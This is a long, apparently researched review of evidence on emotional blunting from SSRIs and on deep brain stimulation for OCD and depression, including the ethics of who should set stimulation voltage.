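Reinforcement sensitivity was lower in the escitalopram group (difference −2.77, 90% interval −5.29 to −0.40), while learning rates and stickiness hardly differed. Volunteers on the drug therefore seem to have learned the values as quickly as the others but acted on them less consistently.

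To see how large such a change is, suppose b is 6 without the drug and 3.2 with it. These values are illustrative, but their difference is close to the one Langley's team estimated.

| Difference in value between the patterns | Chance of the better choice, b = 6 | Chance of the better choice, b = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 1 | More than 0.99 | 0.96 |

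At a difference of 0.5, the person goes from picking the worse pattern about one time in 20 to about one time in six. When one pattern is clearly better, the drug makes little difference, which may partly explain why the error counts were so similar. The estimate is very uncertain. Starting from 6, the ends of the 90% interval would put the chance of the better choice at 0.94 or 0.59, and 90% is a looser standard than the usual 95%.

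We would expect a lower b if outcomes mattered less to people. If the drug halved the weight of every "CORRECT" and "WRONG" and changed nothing else, all the values and the gaps between them would be half as large, so the person would choose exactly as if b had halved. But b would also be lower in someone who cared as much as ever and chose more haphazardly. In *Comparable roles for serotonin in rats and humans*, which compares these results with earlier experiments, Luo, Kanen and colleagues (2023) note that researchers sometimes interpret a low b as exploration, meaning a greater readiness to try the option that currently looks worse, which can be reasonable in a task where the odds do swap.

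A second task supports the finding from the reversal task. Volunteers made a first choice that usually led to one second stage and occasionally to another, and they could win a reward at either. People tend to repeat a first choice that led to a reward, and this tendency was weaker on escitalopram (coefficient −0.34, 95% interval −0.57 to −0.11). This result is statistically stronger than the one from the reversal task, but the raw figures make it harder to interpret. After a reward that came by the usual route, the two groups repeated their choice about equally often (91% on placebo and 92% on escitalopram). After a reward that came by the unusual route, the escitalopram group repeated it less often (81%, against 88% on placebo). Switching can be sensible in that case, because the other first choice is the more reliable way to reach the same second stage.

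The volunteers also filled in questionnaires about depressive symptoms, anxiety, impulsivity, compulsivity, personality and sexual function, among other things. The only significant difference in how the groups changed was that those on escitalopram had more trouble reaching orgasm. Langley and colleagues suggest that these volunteers may have felt less pleasure, but call this speculative, since the drug could interfere with orgasm in other ways. The article gives no scores from the ODQ or any other blunting questionnaire. If any of the questionnaires asked about numbness, the groups' answers did not differ significantly.

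### The same volunteers in the scanner

Sixty-four of the volunteers also did a different learning task in a brain scanner, and this time reinforcement sensitivity was not lower on the drug. Langley, Murray and colleagues showed them pairs of abstract pictures (*Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, 2025). In some pairs, one picture won money 70% of the time and the other 30%. In others, the pictures lost money at the same rates, and in a third kind of pair, neither picture won or lost money.

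The team modelled gains and losses separately, so this experiment could have shown whether the drug reduces sensitivity to both. Reinforcement sensitivity was about the same in the two groups on gain trials (a difference of 0.36, 95% interval −1.00 to 1.71) and on loss trials (0.02, from −0.83 to 0.92). The intervals are too wide to rule out a modest effect, and the task was different. Still, these were nearly all the same people taking the same drug, and a general loss of sensitivity to outcomes should carry over between tasks.

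The only difference in learning was on loss trials, where the escitalopram group had a lower learning rate for punishment (−0.15, 90% interval −0.31 to −0.01). The interval almost reaches zero, and the team made eight comparisons at the 90% level (four parameters on each of two kinds of trial), so one such difference could easily turn up by chance. The groups' choices were equally accurate.

In the scans, the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain, responded less on escitalopram when volunteers learned the result of a gain trial. The effect was fairly large (0.63 standard deviations) and remained significant after correction for testing the whole brain, but a similar drop on loss trials did not. The team argues that the drug may weaken how the brain registers the value of an outcome. But this region is also involved in directing attention and handling uncertainty, and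 responses in areas more often linked to reward, such as the nucleus accumbens, did not differ between the groups.

In *Functional brain responses to emotional faces*, Armand, Langley and colleagues (2024) scanned volunteers from the same trial while they matched photographs of faces. Contrary to the team's prediction, escitalopram did not weaken the amygdala's response to angry and fearful faces. Several other regions responded less to those faces, and parts of the frontal cortex responded more to neutral ones. This doesn't look like general dulling, but the team did not analyse responses to happy faces, so the results don't show whether the drug spared pleasant emotion. Mood scores did not differ between the groups. Five people had left the trial because of side effects, four of them on escitalopram, so the people who reacted most strongly to the drug may be missing from all these results.

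### Chocolate and mouldy strawberries

The best evidence that an SSRI can weaken responses to both pleasant and unpleasant things comes from McCabe's experiment. Her team gave 45 healthy people either citalopram, reboxetine or a placebo for seven days. Citalopram is an SSRI whose active component is escitalopram, and reboxetine is an antidepressant that acts on noradrenaline. On the last day, the volunteers lay in a scanner while the team gave them liquid chocolate or an unpleasant strawberry drink through thin tubes, with or without a picture of chocolate or mouldy strawberries.

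On citalopram, the chocolate produced less activity in the striatum and in a part of the frontal cortex that also responds to reward. The strawberry taste and picture produced less activity in areas that respond to unpleasant things. Reboxetine also weakened the response to the strawberry taste, though less than citalopram did. But it did not reduce the striatum's response to chocolate, and it raised the response in part of the frontal cortex. So not all antidepressants weaken the brain's response to reward.

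After every taste and picture, the volunteers rated how pleasant it was and how much they wanted it. Neither these ratings nor their moods differed between the groups. McCabe and colleagues conclude that reward processing can weaken without a person being aware of it. Another possibility is that activity in these regions is a poor measure of enjoyment, and the citalopram group liked the chocolate as much as they said. With only 15 people in each group and a week of treatment, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out a change in enjoyment too small for the ratings to detect.

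One small trial did find a change in what healthy people reported feeling. In *Effects of paroxetine on emotional functioning and treatment awareness* (2010), 30 psychiatrists and psychologists, chosen because the researchers expected them to be good at observing their own emotions, took either the SSRI paroxetine or a placebo for four weeks. The ten who took paroxetine without knowing whether it was the drug or the placebo reported less "internal emotional experience" by day 28 than at the start, a significantly larger drop than in the placebo group. Ten others took the same dose in a single-blind condition, apparently aware that it was paroxetine, and did not show the same drop. The researchers suggest that awareness of the treatment changes the response to it, but with groups of ten, chance is at least as plausible an explanation.

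### Less hostility and better learning

Other experiments in healthy people fit better with the idea that SSRIs weaken bad feelings and leave good ones alone, or even strengthen them. Knutson and colleagues (1998) gave 26 volunteers paroxetine and 25 a placebo for four weeks, and filmed them solving a puzzle in pairs. The paroxetine group became less hostile and more cooperative and sociable. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* (Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues, 2012) summarizes the result as more social affiliation and less negative affect. General dulling could explain the lower hostility, but people who had stopped caring about others would not be expected to become more sociable. Still, a person who is less irritable can be easier company even if they also feel less joy. This may have been true of the Oxford interviewee who got on so well with her son while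 she was taking fluoxetine.

Knorr's own trial found little change of either kind. Her team gave 80 healthy people either 10 milligrams of escitalopram or a placebo daily for four weeks. Each participant had a parent or sibling who had been depressed. The drug did not significantly change neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, or extraversion, which might fall if people enjoyed company less. The dose was half the one used in Copenhagen, so the result doesn't rule out an effect at higher doses.

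SSRIs have also improved learning in some experiments. Scholl, Kolling and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond negative valence*, found that two weeks of citalopram strengthened healthy people's brain signals for learning about rewards and effort. Responses to the rewards themselves did not grow, and there was some evidence that they shrank in the striatum and part of the frontal cortex. If so, a drug can improve people's learning about rewards while weakening their response to receiving them, and a test of learning would not detect the weaker response. *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood*, an experiment with 64 volunteers, found that an SSRI made people's processing of rewards more positively biased, which the researchers think may improve mood after a delay.

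The results for punishment conflict. Langley and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment by Michely's group in which volunteers who had taken an SSRI for a week learned more from punishment and less from reward. The Copenhagen volunteers learned less from punishment after about three and a half weeks. The length of treatment may explain the difference, since an SSRI's effects on serotonin change over the first weeks, but the tasks and doses also differed.

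These experiments do not establish that SSRIs dull good and bad feelings equally. Langley's reversal task can't test this, because its model uses a single sensitivity parameter, b, for all outcomes and so assumes that any change applies equally to reward and punishment. McCabe's scans show weaker responses to both pleasant and unpleasant stimuli, but the percentage drops in brain activity for chocolate and for strawberries can't be compared to show which feeling was dulled more. The evidence for a weaker response to unpleasant things is somewhat more consistent, and one would expect that effect from a drug that relieves depression. SSRIs probably dull pleasant feeling in some people and not in others.

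### What happens in depressed patients

Results from healthy people may not carry over to patients. *Why do antidepressants take so long to work* (Harmer, Goodwin and Cowen, 2009) argues that antidepressants first shift the balance of emotional processing from negative towards positive, and that mood improves later as the person takes in a less bleak picture of the world. Someone who already has a balanced view has less to gain from such a shift. Amygdala responses have also differed between the two groups. *Early effects of a novel 5-HT4R agonist (PF-04995274) and the SSRI citalopram* (Gillespie, de Cates and colleagues, 2026) found that a week of citalopram weakened the left amygdala's response to emotional faces in depressed patients. In healthy volunteers, Armand's team found no change after three to five weeks of escitalopram, and *Amygdala activity after subchronic escitalopram administration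 in healthy volunteers* (Lukow, Lowther and colleagues) found signs of a stronger response on the right side after just over two weeks.

Some patients regain pleasure on an antidepressant. Wichers and colleagues (2009), in *Reduced stress-sensitivity or increased reward experience*, randomly assigned 83 depressed patients to imipramine or a placebo for six weeks. Before and after treatment, the patients recorded their moods and activities during daily life. Imipramine made their negative mood rise less during unpleasant activities and their positive mood rise more during pleasant ones. Only the larger rise in positive mood distinguished patients who responded to treatment from those who did not.

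The patients who improved on the Hamilton scale were the ones who enjoyed good moments more, which is a serious problem for the view that antidepressants lower depression scores mainly by numbing people. In *Testing an mHealth Momentary Assessment Routine Outcome Monitoring Application*, 34 patients on imipramine went from an average Hamilton score of 24.4 to 8.5 after six weeks and 5.6 after 18. Their everyday positive mood had risen by week 6 and had risen further by week 18, so the falling score was apparently a good guide to how life felt to them.

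But imipramine is a tricyclic, an older class of antidepressant than the SSRIs, and acts on noradrenaline as well as serotonin. Since reboxetine, which acts on noradrenaline, left the striatum's response to chocolate intact in McCabe's experiment, an SSRI might not restore pleasure to the same extent. Someone would have to repeat the Wichers trial with an SSRI to find out.

### From a parameter to a feeling

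Langley and colleagues propose that lower reinforcement sensitivity may partly explain the blunting that patients describe. This is plausible, because a person whose feelings are dulled might well respond less to rewards and punishments. But none of the experiments above compared each volunteer's reinforcement sensitivity with how numb that volunteer felt, so the link is inferred from the similarity between the two effects.

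In *Dissociable effects of acute SSRI (escitalopram) on executive, learning and emotional functions*, Skandali, Rowe and colleagues (2018) gave healthy people a single 20-milligram dose of escitalopram or a placebo and started testing them three hours later. Before the odds swapped, the escitalopram group made more errors (4.6 against 1.8) and more often abandoned a pattern after negative feedback, even when the feedback was misleading. Skandali's team interpreted this as a heightened response to negative feedback, like that of depressed patients. When Luo and colleagues fitted their model to the same choices, they found lower reinforcement sensitivity, though only at the 80% level. The same choices can therefore look like oversensitivity to negative feedback or a blunted response to all feedback, depending on the analysis.

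The rewards in these tasks, such as a word on a screen or a small sum of money, are also very slight. They have little in common with the things the Oxford interviewees complained of losing their feelings for, such as a holiday, a new baby or a death in the family. Someone might respond normally to "CORRECT" and still feel nothing at a funeral, so an unchanged b would not show that a new antidepressant is free of blunting.

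The Copenhagen trial is decent evidence that an SSRI can change how people without depression respond to outcomes, but much weaker evidence that the drug made them feel less. To connect the two, researchers could give healthy volunteers the ODQ's statements about current feelings before and after several weeks on an SSRI or a placebo, and estimate their sensitivity to gains and to losses separately at the same visits. If the drug causes blunting by reducing sensitivity to rewards and punishments, the volunteers whose sensitivity falls most should also report the most numbness.

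## Stimulating the nucleus accumbens: reported happiness changed by voltage

An antidepressant usually takes weeks to change how a patient feels, and by then other things in the patient's life may have changed. Stimulating the nucleus accumbens can change reported feeling within a single appointment. In Tübingen, Germany, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik asked a patient to rate how he felt at a series of voltages. Synofzik and two colleagues discussed the case in a medical journal in 2012, and the science writer Lone Frank retells it in the Nautilus article *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*

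The patient was a 33-year-old man who had long suffered from generalized anxiety and severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have recurring unwanted thoughts, feel driven to repeat acts such as washing and checking, or both. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens a few years earlier, and the stimulation had worked fairly well. When he came in for a new battery, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his wellbeing, anxiety and inner tension from 1 to 10 at each setting.

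| Voltage | Wellbeing | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 V | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 V | 3 | 6 |
| 3 V | Roughly normal (no number given) | Roughly normal (no number given) |
| 4 V | 10 | None |
| 5 V | "Fantastic but a bit too much" (no number given) | 7 |

At 4 volts the man broke into a huge smile and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy was almost out of control, and he was nearly as anxious as he had been at 1 volt. If he knew the voltage was going up, hope may have raised some of his ratings, but it would not explain why the anxiety came back. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes another person with OCD who also smiled and felt euphoric during stimulation of the same region.

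The man's rating rose from 3 to 10 between 2 volts and 4, although nothing in his life had changed. When people say they feel wonderful, we can usually guess that something has gone well for them, but here that guess would be wrong. None of the Hamilton depression scale's 17 items gives points for elation, so his total would probably have looked better at 4 volts than at 3. Unlike patients with blunting, he felt too much, and he was not being treated for depression. But his case shows more plainly than any drug study that a doctor can change a patient's reported feeling without first improving anything else.

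Ratings of both wellbeing and anxiety were best at 4 volts, but the patient and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which left the patient feeling more or less normal and would not drain the $5,000 battery too quickly. The next day, before going home, the patient said he felt fine but needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. He asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up, and Synofzik refused.

### The reasons for refusing

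Synofzik and his colleagues argued that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants them to. They wrote that patients "don't decide how to calibrate a heart pacemaker" either. Frank objects in Nautilus that few people know how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own disposition.

The pacemaker comparison is weak because a cardiologist can check the setting from a recording of the heart, whatever the patient thinks of it. Synofzik found his setting by asking the patient. He had trusted the man's answers when they chose 3 volts, so he needed a further reason to overrule him the next day. Frank's objection also goes too far. The man was the best authority on how he felt at 4 volts that day, but that doesn't mean he could foresee how a month at 4 volts would affect him or the people around him.

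One developer of brain stimulators, in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, says that a heart pacemaker affects someone as an individual only indirectly, if at all, whereas stimulating the brain's reward pathways produces pleasure and alters responses that are part of the person's character. The patient therefore has a stronger claim to a say in the stimulator's setting, and the doctor also has more to worry about.

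Synofzik told the patient that permanent rapture might be unhealthy, because people should leave room for their mood to swing both ways and be able to experience good events as good. Of Synofzik's reasons, this one comes closest to a worry about blunting. A man who already rates himself at 10 on an ordinary morning can't give a higher rating when a friend visits. That is partly a limit of the scale, though, and there are no measurements of whether the patient responded less to events at the higher setting. The patient could have recorded his moods through the day for a week at each voltage, as the depressed patients in the imipramine trial did.

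He had also asked for much less than rapture. His wellbeing rating rose by only one point between 1 and 2 volts but by seven between 2 and 4, so a small increase in voltage might have had very little effect or a large one. If his stimulator allowed half-volt steps, as in the subcallosal cingulate trial, they could have tried 3.5 volts and met again a week later.

Synofzik and his colleagues did not think it necessarily unethical to raise someone's happiness with electrodes. They objected that nobody had shown that it benefits people, and that it is expensive, at about $20,000 for the system and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care. This is a good argument against operating on healthy people who would like to be happier, but it hardly applies to a man who already had the electrodes, since the only extra expense came from the battery running down sooner.

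The therapeutic level is also unclear. The man was being treated for anxiety as well as OCD, and his anxiety disappeared at 4 volts, so he could have said that he was asking for more of the same treatment. The best reply is that 4 volts was too risky. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2015) reviews earlier trials and notes many reports of brief hypomania (an abnormally elated and driven state) and one of full mania after stimulation in or near this region. Both went away once doctors adjusted the settings. Synofzik therefore had good grounds for refusing to send the man home at 4 volts, but much weaker grounds for refusing any increase at all.

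### A patient who was happy with her symptoms unchanged

The Dutch ethicist Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, examines a harder case, which the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys described in a newspaper interview. Denys's team operated on a young woman with OCD. Her compulsions did not lessen, but at one setting she suddenly felt very happy. She asked him to keep that setting because she finally felt well. Denys answered that his job was to rid her of her complaints, "not to make you happy", and turned the device off.

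Denys thought that doctors who acted otherwise would be trading in happiness. Schermer doesn't find this convincing as a general rule. On some accounts of health, a person is healthy if she can reach her most important goals, and happiness could well be one of them. Doctors also do things that cure no disease, such as cosmetic surgery. But she points out that a doctor may be allowed to do something without being obliged to do it. Few people would judge a surgeon as harshly for declining to reshape a nose as for declining to remove an appendix. Surgeons' time is also scarce, and Schermer would rather they spent it on the seriously ill.

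Schermer then asks whether the woman was better off. She uses a test from the philosopher Wayne Sumner, who holds that a person's life goes well if she is satisfied with it, provided that she knows the facts and judges by her own values. Schermer suspects that a woman who knew that the current was causing her mood, and that her compulsions still took up her day, would not be satisfied for long. But if the woman understood all this and still judged her life better with the stimulation on, Schermer accepts that it was better, and that a doctor with no alternatives left would be paternalistic to insist that she go on suffering.

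The stimulation might influence the judgment too. Schermer answers that a changed outlook counts as the patient's own if she knows how it came about and approves of it afterwards. But a current strong enough to make her content may well also make her approve of the change. Some philosophers therefore require approval before the change, and Schermer agrees that it would be reassuring if a patient gave the same answer with the device on and off. That would be a useful check, but the answer with the device off is biased too, because the patient is miserable again and may agree to anything that promises relief.

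Schermer concludes that stopping was probably justified. Much depends on whether Denys had other settings left to try. If he did, stopping was an ordinary part of the search for one that would relieve her compulsions. If not, he took away the only benefit she had received from brain surgery. It isn't clear from the newspaper story, Schermer's only source, whether he had any left.

### Confidence, lightness and indifference in Amsterdam

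Denys later co-wrote two interview studies that make his decision look more doubtful. The patients, all from his hospital in Amsterdam, had treatment-resistant OCD and electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2013) drew on interviews with 14 patients, and the 2015 study on interviews with 18, apparently including many of the same people.

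Some patients noticed a change within seconds or minutes of the device coming on. One compared it to suddenly being very much in love and feeling lighter. Another felt happier, less anxious and "somewhat more indifferent. Like: What do I care?" A third stopped looking up to the doctors around the table and saw them as ordinary people.

Other changes came over months. In the larger study, 7 of the 18 said they had more confidence with other people, 13 dared to make plans and do things again, and 14 took more interest in the world around them. One man arranged to go to university, twenty years after OCD had kept him from it. Another, who used to feel as if a brick were pressing on his head, said it had become lighter. The stimulation changed how these people described their mood and also led them to do things they had avoided for years, which a rating taken in the first minutes could not have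 predicted.

The indifference they described overlaps with emotional blunting, but for most of them it seems to have been narrower. They cared less about dirty dishes and spilled coffee but more about friends, the news and old hobbies, whereas general blunting would have reduced their interest in all of these. In a few cases the indifference spread further. Several patients had less patience for other people's troubles, and one woman regretted becoming less curious about the world and less interested in people. Another patient said he had stopped worrying about anything, and he refused an assignment from his boss without any fear of losing his job. That may have been a gain for a man who had always said yes to everything, but his wife and children found him very difficult to live with after the change.

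Several others also said their partners were much less enthusiastic about the changes than they were. Three patients had become more aggressive, mostly in traffic, and some of them learned this only when other people told them. One had become sloppy and was surprised that he didn't mind. These reports are the best evidence against treating patients as complete experts on their own state. Patients who can say how they feel may still miss a change in how they behave, especially if the stimulation has also made them worry less about it.

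Their symptom scores were not a reliable guide either. Doctors count a patient as a responder if the score on the Yale-Brown Obsessive-Compulsive Scale, the standard measure of OCD, falls by at least 35%. Eleven of the 18 qualified. But some patients whose scores had barely changed told de Haan and colleagues that life had become much more liveable, enough to make the difference between being suicidal and not. Others had better scores but still suffered a great deal. An earlier study of Amsterdam patients, cited by de Haan's team, found that quality of life improved for both responders and non-responders, except in their social lives.

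One man's account resembles that of the woman whose device Denys turned off. On the way home after doctors switched on his device, he whistled along to the radio, though he was as busy as ever with his compulsions and anxiety. He wasn't sure whether he was really cheerful or only acting cheerful, but with the stimulation off he could do neither. All 18 patients preferred to have the stimulation, including those who were disappointed with it.

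These interviews can't show how often any of this happens, because the team chose patients for the variety of their experiences, and therapists recommended some who were good at describing them. Patients who receive stimulation in Amsterdam also get cognitive behavioural therapy, which may account for some of the new confidence. Like the Tübingen patient, these people had electrodes because of OCD, so the same current might feel different to someone whose main problem is depression.

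### Who should decide the setting

The strongest warning against letting patients control the stimulation is a 1986 report in the journal *Pain*, partly reproduced in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain, and she could adjust the current herself. She soon found that it also produced erotic sensations, which were best when the current was at 75% of the maximum, with short bursts at full strength.

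At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her own hygiene. She had attacks of rapid heartbeat, wore a sore into the fingertip she used on the dial, and tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged others to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the stimulator back. In the last two years the report covers, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive.

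Her heavy use of the device does not show that she enjoyed it. *Can they Feel?* summarizes research that separates "liking", the pleasure itself, from "wanting", the drive to get it. The two usually go together but depend on different brain mechanisms. She begged other people to keep the device away from her, so she may have wanted it much more than she liked it. A patient's choices are therefore no safer than her reports as a measure of how her life is going.

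Her electrode was in a different place from the Tübingen patient's, and the way she used it differed even more. Each turn of her dial brought an immediate reward, which can easily build a habit. He had asked a doctor to set a somewhat higher voltage and then leave it alone. A fixed setting gives the patient nothing to adjust, so her case is a stronger argument against letting patients control the voltage themselves than for ignoring their requests.

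Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who stimulates the subcallosal cingulate to remove distress without inducing pleasure, told Frank that anyone who stimulates the reward system will end up with patients who demand "more and more current". The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who treats depression by stimulating a reward pathway, replied that he had never seen hypomania in his patients. At too high a setting, he said, the worst they felt was a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. His experience is reassuring about elation, but it doesn't show whether patients would demand more current.

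Researchers who work on these devices are cautious about using them to lift the mood of people who aren't ill. In *Researchers' Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement* (2022), 70% of the 23 people interviewed thought that some kind of enhancement would become technically feasible, but all of them thought it was too early to consider. There is less evidence about how much control patients want. In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (2021), people with Parkinson's disease apparently wanted somewhat less control as time passed. But they could only turn the device on or off, and most had no reason to turn it off, so we can learn little from their answers about people who could choose how happy to be.

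The doctor, who knows where hypomania and other harms tend to begin, could reasonably set the limits and give the patient a real choice within them. Because each setting may change what the patient wants, the patient should choose more than once, and the doctor should also ask someone who lives with the patient how things are going. This takes more appointments than refusing, but a patient who is refused may stop coming altogether. The man in Tübingen went home at 3 volts and soon stopped coming to his check-ups. Frank wonders whether he found another doctor willing to turn the voltage up.

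## Stimulating the subcallosal cingulate: scores that worsen as feeling returns

Helen Mayberg and her colleagues stimulate the subcallosal cingulate to take painful feeling away. They describe patients who begin to feel more, both good and bad, and whose depression scores get worse for a while because of it. Unlike the man in Tübingen, who was at risk of feeling too good, these patients might have been expected to feel too little, since a treatment that weakens painful feeling could weaken pleasant feeling too, as SSRIs seem to in some people.

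### Does stimulation dull feeling?

Nobody seems to have given the ODQ to patients who receive DBS for depression, so we have no figure to compare with the 46% in Goodwin's survey. Much of what we know about how these patients feel comes from a few interviews.

Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2021), in *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain*, interviewed six patients and five of their relatives in an Australian trial. The electrodes were in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small region that may have fairly direct connections to the amygdala. The patients had been diagnosed between 8 and 42 years earlier, and no standard treatment had worked. The first interviews took place before surgery and the second 9 to 11 months after stimulation began, though one patient missed the second because it would have been too burdensome. By then two patients had improved in a way that mattered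 to them, three had gained little or nothing, and one was more depressed.

The unwelcome effects Thomson and colleagues list include irritability, anxiety, confusion, poor sleep, mania and urges to self-harm, but not numbness. At some settings patients lost energy and motivation, which is closer to apathy. Patients also had to adjust to new emotions, including joy, anger and pride. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (Thomson, Segrave and colleagues, 2023) quotes a woman who went to the shops after surgery with a bald, bandaged head and didn't care how she looked. Once the device was on, she began to worry about her appearance, which was unpleasant but the opposite of blunting.

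However, six people is a very small sample, and the interviewer asked about expectations, personality and relationships, so a patient who felt slightly flat might not have thought to mention it.

In the same interviews, one relative said that electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which doctors induce a brief seizure under general anaesthetic, had left the patient "pretty much like a zombie". The patient was also severely depressed, so ECT may not have been responsible, and a single remark can't show how common the problem is. *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) cites a report on an intensive form of magnetic stimulation, which doctors apply from outside the skull. When aimed at the subcallosal cingulate's connections, it relieved slowness or lassitude early on. That would be surprising if the treatment usually caused apathy, but a person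 can have more energy and still feel numb.

The evidence of flatness is better for DBS in Parkinson's disease, where surgeons often place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a region involved in movement. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Apathy following Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation of Subthalamic Nucleus in Parkinson's Disease*, pooled nine studies and found that apathy scores rose by 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.17 to 0.52), which leaves the average patient more apathetic than about 64% of patients were before surgery. A trial protocol, *A multicenter double-blind randomized crossover study*, puts the share of patients with apathy afterwards anywhere from 21% to 78%, and treats emotional flatness as part of apathy. Doctors usually reduce patients' dopamine drugs after the operation, which could cause apathy by itself, but the review *Treatment of Apathy in Parkinson's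 Disease and Implications for Underlying Pathophysiology* cites a meta-analysis in which the increase in apathy did not depend on the reduction. Because these patients have a different illness and electrodes in a different place, their apathy is a good reason to check depressed patients for blunting but doesn't show that they have it.

### Mental pain or lost pleasure

Mayberg and Thomas Schläpfer, the psychiatrist who stimulates a reward pathway, disagree about what DBS should relieve because they disagree about what depression is.

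Mayberg chose the subcallosal cingulate because it looked overactive in depressed people, became active when anyone thought of something sad, and became less active after successful treatment. As she told Frank in Nautilus, she and the surgeon Andres Lozano first tried stimulating it in May 2003, in a former nurse who was awake on the operating table. At the lowest contact on the electrode, even 9 volts had no effect. When they applied 6 volts at the next contact, the patient asked whether they were doing something to her. She felt a sudden great calm and a lightness, like noticing the first green shoots after a long winter. The feeling disappeared when they switched off the current.

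Mayberg concluded that depression is an active process that causes mental pain, and that doctors have to stop it before anything else can improve. She compares this to taking a foot off the brake. She says she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0", and the rest is up to them. One patient with a past drinking problem went home after the operation and waited to feel intoxicated, until Mayberg explained that the feeling would not come.

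Schläpfer thinks the central symptom is anhedonia and that mental pain comes on top of it. As a student, he began reciting the nine textbook symptoms of depression to an old professor, who interrupted to say there was only one: nothing gives the patient pleasure. He and the surgeon Volker Coenen therefore stimulate the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres involved in reward.

The disagreement affects what counts as a cure. If a patient no longer suffers but enjoys nothing, Mayberg would say the depression has gone and the patient now has a life to rebuild, while Schläpfer would say the patient is still ill. The diagnostic manual doesn't settle this, since either low mood or lost pleasure can be the core symptom of depression.

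If Schläpfer is right, stimulating reward regions should restore pleasure first. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* reports that his group stimulated the nucleus accumbens and found no significant improvement on individual rating-scale items, including "inability to feel". Stimulating the medial forebrain bundle gave better results. According to *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, MADRS scores halved in six of seven patients, and four of the seven rated themselves at least 50% better in under a week. Anxiety and other symptoms improved too, so the effect was not specific to pleasure. This would fit Schläpfer's view that the ability to enjoy things drives most of the rest of mental life. But a placebo effect would also improve everything at once, and the patients all knew the device was on.

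Mayberg's theory has a similar difficulty. In *Affective bias predicts changes in depression during deep brain stimulation therapy* (2025), Cui, Mocchi and colleagues asked ten patients to rate photographs of faces from "very sad" to "very happy" before and during treatment. All had electrodes in the subcallosal cingulate, and two also had them in a reward region. Before treatment, the patients rated happy faces as less happy than 86 people without depression did. By the end, this bias had reversed slightly, while their ratings of sad faces had hardly changed. If the stimulation only removed mental pain, one might expect the ratings of sad faces to change most.

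The result is also some evidence against general blunting, which might make happy faces look more neutral, although recognizing happiness in a photograph is different from feeling it. The study had no sham group. Its before-and-after comparison also treated the individual ratings as independent, although they came from only ten people, which makes the change look more certain than it is.

Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg suggest that stimulating different targets relieves different symptoms. In their account, stimulating the medial forebrain bundle or the nearby internal capsule at first mainly brings positive mood and relieves anhedonia, while stimulating the subcallosal cingulate quickly relieves negative mood and physical slowness. They also cite work suggesting that the bed nucleus may suit patients with both depression and anxiety. On this view, Mayberg and Schläpfer could both be right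 about their own targets. Mayberg had already told Frank that many people with anhedonia might benefit from an electrode in the reward system, although she would not call their condition depression.

Runia and colleagues, whose study prompted the commentary, followed 34 patients for between 2 and 15 years and found that mood, pleasure and hope improved before anxiety, sleep and physical symptoms. All 34 had electrodes in the internal capsule or the medial forebrain bundle, so the study can't test how these targets compare with the subcallosal cingulate. Figee and colleagues attribute the differences between targets to the fibres that pass through each one. This is plausible, but nobody has randomly assigned similar patients to different targets and compared which feelings returned.

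### The trials with a sham group

Early trials of stimulating the subcallosal cingulate looked very promising. Khairuddin, Ngo and colleagues (2020) report in *A Decade of Progress in Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subcallosal Cingulate* that four of Mayberg's first six patients responded, as did 11 of 20 in a later trial led by Lozano. But all these patients knew they were receiving real stimulation.

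The first large controlled trial, BROADEN, failed to show that DBS works. The investigators planned to recruit 201 patients, implant electrodes in all of them, and leave the stimulation off in some without telling them. After 90 patients had joined, an analysis found no significant difference between the groups, and the trial stopped early. Another company-sponsored trial, of a target close to the nucleus accumbens, also failed to show a benefit.

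Seventy-seven BROADEN patients went on to receive open-label stimulation for up to two years. About half (38) responded and about a quarter (20) reached remission. These are good results for people whose current episode had lasted 12 years on average, but without a sham group, the stimulation's contribution is unknown. The investigators suggested that such long illnesses may be harder to treat, since most earlier studies had recruited people three to five years into an episode. They also suggested that some patients may have received stimulation through the wrong contacts. Both explanations are reasonable, but the investigators offered them after seeing the result.

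Patients given sham stimulation may also benefit from the operation itself. Khairuddin and colleagues describe a study of eight patients in which the four who took anti-inflammatory drugs had a weaker antidepressant response. This suggests that inflammation around a newly inserted electrode may relieve depression for a time. If so, both groups in a trial would improve early on, and investigators would need to wait longer to see any difference between them.

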